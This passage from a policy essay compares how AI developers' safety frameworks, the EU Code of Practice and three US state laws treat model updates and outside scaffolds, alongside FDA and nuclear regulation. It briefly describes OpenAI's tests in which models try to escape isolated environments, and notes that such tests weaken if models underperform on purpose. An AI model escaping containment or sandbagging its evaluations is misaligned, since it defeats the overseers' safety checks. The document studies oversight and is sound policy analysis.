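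The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI planned more automated testing because it was increasingly updating models without fully retraining them. Staff would supplement the automated tests with deeper reviews and could reopen an assessment when new data appeared. Automation makes frequent testing practical, but staff must still look for new data to know when to reopen an assessment.

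In August 2026, OpenAI applied the framework to its model Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra did well enough on preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can independently find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems. Before finally deciding whether Astra had reached it, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, increased the protection of its weights, and paused work that did not meet the stricter security requirements.

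The company had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. In both cases, it acted because it was uncertain, much as Anthropic did under version 2.2. With Astra, it acted before release, when tighter security could still protect the weights and no customer depended on the model.

OpenAI then began rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The timing resembles that of Anthropic's rewrite. A developer learns the most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, but that is also when a stricter rule becomes burdensome, so outsiders have reason to examine any change made at that point. OpenAI's pauses and stronger security are evidence that it was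 not simply relaxing its rules.

By November, the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, use by employees and wider release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. For instance, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

These safety cases rely heavily on safeguards and evidence of good behaviour. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on keeping models off the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so the test gets harder as the models improve. This is a useful alternative to guessing how long a safeguard will last, but the test is weaker if the models don't try their hardest.

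Reviews between stages also catch wider access, which can let the same model do more harm without changing its capability score. They are less useful for catching improvements after release, because a publicly available model does not move to another stage when somebody publishes a better scaffold. Its safety case therefore also needs a retest or an expiry date.

### Google DeepMind and developers with fixed intervals

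Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which are test results that warn before a model reaches one of the company's Critical Capability Levels. The distance between the alert and the critical level is its "safety buffer". To judge whether the buffer is large enough, an outsider needs to know its size and how much a model could improve before the next test. Anthropic's first policy gave both numbers, with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute and a test at least every fourfold increase.

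*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, gives Google DeepMind only 10% for the frequency of its evaluations. The company says it may update its safety cases and safeguards if monitoring after release makes this necessary. In principle, this covers improvements that users make to a model, but the company decides what counts as necessary.

Some developers have more specific rules. Naver, a South Korean technology company, tests its models every three months or when performance increases sixfold. Microsoft repeats its evaluations at least every six months to assess progress in fine-tuning, tools and other enhancements. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, prepares detailed internal reports on its capability evaluations at least every six months and shares them with its AI governance board.

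| Developer | Time limit | Capability limit | Score for evaluation frequency | Score for post-training enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before version 3.0 | Six months | Fourfold | 100% | 50% |
| Naver | Three months | Sixfold | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | Six months | None credited | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | Six months | None credited | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | No regular interval credited | None credited | 10% | 25% |
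| OpenAI | No regular interval credited | None credited | 0% | 25% |

Naver's interval is shorter than Anthropic's old one, but whether its rule is stricter depends on how quickly enhancements improve a model. If Naver measures performance in effective compute and enhancements triple a model's capability each year, the model could become 7.9 times as capable before either of Naver's limits applied, compared with 6.9 times under Anthropic's rule. If enhancements increased capability tenfold each year, Naver's rule would be stricter, allowing a maximum increase of 10.7 times compared with 12.6 under Anthropic's. Developers therefore benefit more from frequent tests if they expect rapid progress in scaffolding, and from a low capability limit if they expect large training runs.

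### Outside scores for post-training enhancements

SaferAI researchers scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria. For full marks on evaluation frequency, a company had to limit both the time and the increase in training scale between evaluations, and justify both limits. For post-training enhancements, the researchers looked for an explanation of how the company includes such gains in its measurements, a stated safety margin, or both. They wanted the company to base the margin on forecasts from past progress and to account for how reasoning models benefit from extra computation.

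No company scored more than 50% on enhancements, six scored zero, and the median was 5%. Anthropic earned its 50% for considering widely accessible enhancements, and Microsoft earned the same score for running evaluations every six months. Of the four broad areas scored, governance had the widest gap between typical and best practice, and companies can borrow governance practices from older industries.

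Anthropic's scores reflect its policy before version 3.0, which came out while the researchers were writing. It scored 100% for frequency because it had both kinds of limit, so a policy without the fourfold trigger would not get the same score. The researchers praised Anthropic for publishing its reasons for the rewrite, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, which had changed their policies without clear justification.

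The overall scores contain very little information about buffers. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, but full marks on the criterion for enhancements add only 0.75 percentage points to the total. The score on that criterion is more useful to anyone choosing a developer or writing a rule about later capability gains.

The researchers also scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. A developer with careful private forecasts could receive no marks. A developer also may not fully carry out what its policy says. For example, Anthropic's first policy stated a buffer and two testing intervals, but the company later found that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer.

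## What laws and regulators require when a model changes

Anthropic could drop its sixfold buffer and its fourfold trigger because it had set both rules itself. The European Union and three US states now have laws covering frontier models, and developers write their policies partly to comply with these laws. The EU's rules explicitly cover gains from tools and extra computation, while the state laws mostly leave each developer to decide which changes count.

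### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A provider can meet those duties by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), or it may show compliance in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission will begin enforcing them a year later.

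The Code requires a buffer, which it calls a safety margin. For each major risk, a provider defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. When the provider judges whether the risk is acceptable, it must leave room for capability improvements after the assessment, for under-elicitation and other test errors, and for safeguards that people may get around. These correspond to the later gains, the elicitation shortfall and the later weakening of safeguards in the buffer calculation. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but gives no figure.

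The provider explains its margin in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification would no longer hold, and describe how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months. The developer in the hacking example would therefore have to disclose its buffer of 20 exercises and the retest score at which its case fails. The public may see much less, because providers publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce the risk.

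A provider has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The examples in the Code include:

- one of the conditions listed in the report has occurred;
- the model's capabilities have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more computation per answer;
- people are using the model differently or have built it into different systems;
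- new developments suggest that the original tests were materially inaccurate.

The deadline depends on who caused the change. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish a full reassessment and update the report before releasing the new version, although it can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply. For other changes, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem, which the Code doesn't define in days or months. The choice of deadline would matter a lot in the worked example, where a new case took three months to prepare and the buffer lasted eight.

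Providers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. This does not apply if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model. Between full assessments, providers run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify. The trigger points can be based on time, training compute, computation per answer, user access or the tools available to the model.

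The six-month rule covers only a provider's most capable models, so it may stop applying to an older model once the provider has released several better ones, even though customers can still use the old model and build new scaffolds for it. The provider would still have to update the report if it learned of a dangerous improvement, but it would have no deadline for checking. Anthropic's current policy is stricter because its regular Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model.

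The exemption for similar models could allow capability to drift upward. A model qualifies only if it scores no higher than a reference model on lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the provider foresees no materially different risk. The provider may disregard minor capability increases that don't materially raise the risk. A model that has completed the assessment process can apparently serve as the next reference, so a series of minor increases could add up, as with the five updates that each multiplied capability by 1.4.

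### Companies that modify someone else's model

The Commission has separate guidelines for companies that modify another provider's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

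The threshold for a model trained with 10^26 operations is about 3.3 × 10^25. That is more than three times the 10% limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues and over 600 times the hacking developer's trigger of 5 × 10^22. Reaching the threshold would cost about $56 million at the price estimated for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the model on 5,000 worked hacking solutions would use less than a hundred-thousandth of that compute.

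If a company can't be expected to know or estimate the original compute, it uses a default threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, a company that didn't know the original compute would become a provider after a tenth as much training as one that did.

Few companies will cross either threshold, as the European Commission intended. Its *General FAQ* describes this as happening only in exceptional circumstances. Cursor's Composer 2 would be an exception if Cursor offered it in the EU, because Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's training, or nine times the threshold. Even then, Cursor's duties would cover only its modification.

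The threshold does not apply to the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any later training by that provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute the training uses. The Code's rules on updating the Model Report cover this training instead.

Under these rules, the original provider remains largely responsible when outsiders use a little compute to train a model to be more capable. A scaffold uses no training compute, so its developer would not become a provider under the compute test, however much the scaffold changed the model's capabilities.

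### Three state laws with the same phrase

California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws that share one core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

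California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every frontier developer must report basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

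The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. One developer could choose to write a new report after a fourfold increase in effective compute, another when the model solves 15 more exercises on a hacking test, and a third could rely on its own judgement. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they don't need to state any criterion.

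A large developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a precise trigger enforceable, which is useful to the public but gives the developer a reason to keep its wording vague.

New York uses the same phrase. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the state's original RAISE Act required no such transparency report and that legislators added it by amendment. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to describe their frameworks "in detail" and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also uses the phrase and requires an annual audit by an independent third party.

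| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Who defines a substantial modification | Developer | Developer, though the state can add reporting rules | Developer |
| Outside check on compliance | No mandatory audit | No mandatory audit | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Summaries of assessed risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule set by the developer | Every three months, or another schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or another schedule the state accepts |
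| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The Illinois auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The audit should expose a developer that ignores its own criterion for a substantial modification, but it may do little about a weak criterion, because the law doesn't specify what a good one would be.

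### Whether a scaffold is a modification

None of the three state laws mentions scaffolding, so the answer depends on how one reads their definitions. They define deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This wording separates modification from combination, and a scaffold is software combined with a model. In their rules for counting training compute, the laws also mention fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other material modifications", which suggests that legislators were thinking mainly of changes to the weights.

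The California and New York laws can arguably be read to cover more than changes to a model's weights. Both define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and they define weights separately, as parameters within the model. A developer that sells a model with a new scaffold might therefore be deploying a modified version even if the weights are identical. This reading is plausible for the developer's own products, and a framework could remove the doubt by listing new scaffolds and tools as possible substantial modifications.

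The transparency report requirement doesn't cover scaffolds that outsiders build, however broadly "modified" is defined. A report is due only when the developer deploys something, and the developer isn't deploying anything when an outsider publishes a program for running its model.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that teaches a beginner to break into computers would probably fall outside the definition, but a new agent scaffold might let the same model carry out the attack alone, which could bring it within the definition. The developer should therefore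 reconsider whether the definition applies whenever a scaffold makes its model more autonomous.

### Medical software and nuclear plants

Regulators of medical software were dealing with products that keep changing before most AI laws existed. A maker must normally file a new submission with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the maker agree a "predetermined change control plan" with the agency in advance. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

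The FDA's guidance divides such a plan into a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds at least 95% of strokes on a fixed test. If a retrained version finds only 93%, the company can't release it under the plan. Software that also looks for tumours would need a new submission because it would have a different intended use.

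An AI safety case could use the same method for the developer's own updates. The developer in the hacking example could list the permitted kinds of training, set the test in advance and release any version that stays within the limits. The important difference from the state laws is that the regulator approves the plan before the maker relies on it. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own criterion and only has to publish it.

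The test would need an upper limit on capability as well as a lower one. A medical regulator mostly worries that an update will make the software worse at its job, so an improvement passes. An inability argument depends on the model remaining bad at something, so an update that makes it better at finding software flaws may invalidate the case even if customers welcome it. A general-purpose model also lacks the single intended use that keeps a medical plan manageable. A plan for the hacking risk would not show that the same update was harmless in biology.

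British nuclear regulation has separate rules for modifying a plant and for reviewing its safety case over time. Under condition 22 of the standard site licence, an operator must control any modification to its plant or processes that may affect safety, and classify it by its importance to safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can require the operator to get its consent before starting a significant modification or moving from one stage to the next. Condition 15 requires periodic reviews of the safety case. Operators usually carry out a major review every ten years, comparing the plant with modern standards and taking account of ageing, operating experience and new knowledge about hazards.

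Classifying changes by significance would suit AI developers that release frequent small updates, as long as they also count the updates' combined effect. The ten-year interval would be too long, because under the cautious estimate in the worked example, the whole safety case would remain valid for eight months.

Both regimes also assume that the maker or operator controls the important changes. Outsiders cannot raise the power of every reactor of a given design by publishing a file, but they can publish a better scaffold that reaches every customer of an AI model within days, without the developer modifying anything or necessarily knowing that the scaffold exists.

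The nuclear review offers a partial answer because it covers changes in knowledge as well as changes to the plant. If a new study found that floods at a site could be a metre higher than engineers had believed, the operator would have to reconsider its safety case even though the reactor had not changed. Similarly, a publicly released scaffold can disprove a claim in an AI safety case without any change to the model's weights. An AI rule can cover this by requiring a review whenever new evidence undermines the safety argument.

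### The same weights with a new scaffold

Suppose that in the fifth month after release, a university group publishes an agent scaffold that raises the hacking model's score from 30 exercises to 65, above the threshold of 60. The developer has not changed the weights, and the scaffold works through the ordinary API. For comparison, suppose the developer had built the scaffold and wanted to sell it as a product.

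| Rule | The developer launches the scaffold | Outsiders publish the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Full reassessment and updated report before launch | Updated report within a reasonable time after the developer becomes aware |
| EU one-third compute threshold | Does not apply to the original provider | Not reached, because a scaffold uses no training compute |
| California SB 53 | New report if the developer's criterion covers scaffolds | No new report |
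| New York RAISE Act | As in California, unless the state adds a rule | No new report, unless the state adds a rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, with an annual audit of compliance from 2028 | No new report |
| A plan like the FDA's | New submission unless the plan allows the change | Not covered by a plan for the maker's own changes |
| Rules like those for British nuclear sites | Classification, and possibly the regulator's consent | Review of the safety case in the light of new knowledge |

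The Code gives the strongest answer of the AI rules. It calls for an update because people have built the model into a new kind of system and the old tests have turned out to be materially inaccurate. These grounds are separate from a change in capabilities, so they apply even if the developer argues that the weights could always have produced this result with the right software. Signatories should also interpret the Code's measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

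If the risk is no longer acceptable, the European Commission's Code requires the provider to take appropriate measures as well as writing a new report. These could include adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and the provider must then assess the risk again. The same applies if the provider can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, so if retests had shown the score rising steadily, the developer should have acted before it reached 60.

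All of this depends on the developer finding out about the scaffold. The Code requires providers to monitor their models after release and suggests watching software repositories, public forums and leaderboards. Providers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. If the developer missed the scaffold, the next chance to catch it would be the six-month update, which in this example comes a month after publication. Monitoring and the six-month update could both miss a scaffold that was kept secret.

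In the three states, the old transparency report could remain online unchanged, but other duties might still apply. If a large developer's framework promised quarterly retests with the best public scaffold, failing to run them would violate the framework. The developer also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it could violate that rule if it kept telling the public that the model posed no such risk after learning that the model could carry out a major attack unaided. The improvement itself isn't a critical safety incident, because most of the definition requires that someone has already been harmed, and the rest covers a model that deceives its developer.

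New York could close some of this gap without another law. The new office could use its rulemaking power to require a developer to update its risk summary whenever it learns that a public technique has taken one of its models past a capability threshold in its framework. That rule would avoid the argument over what counts as a modification. It would also need to require regular retests with public scaffolds.
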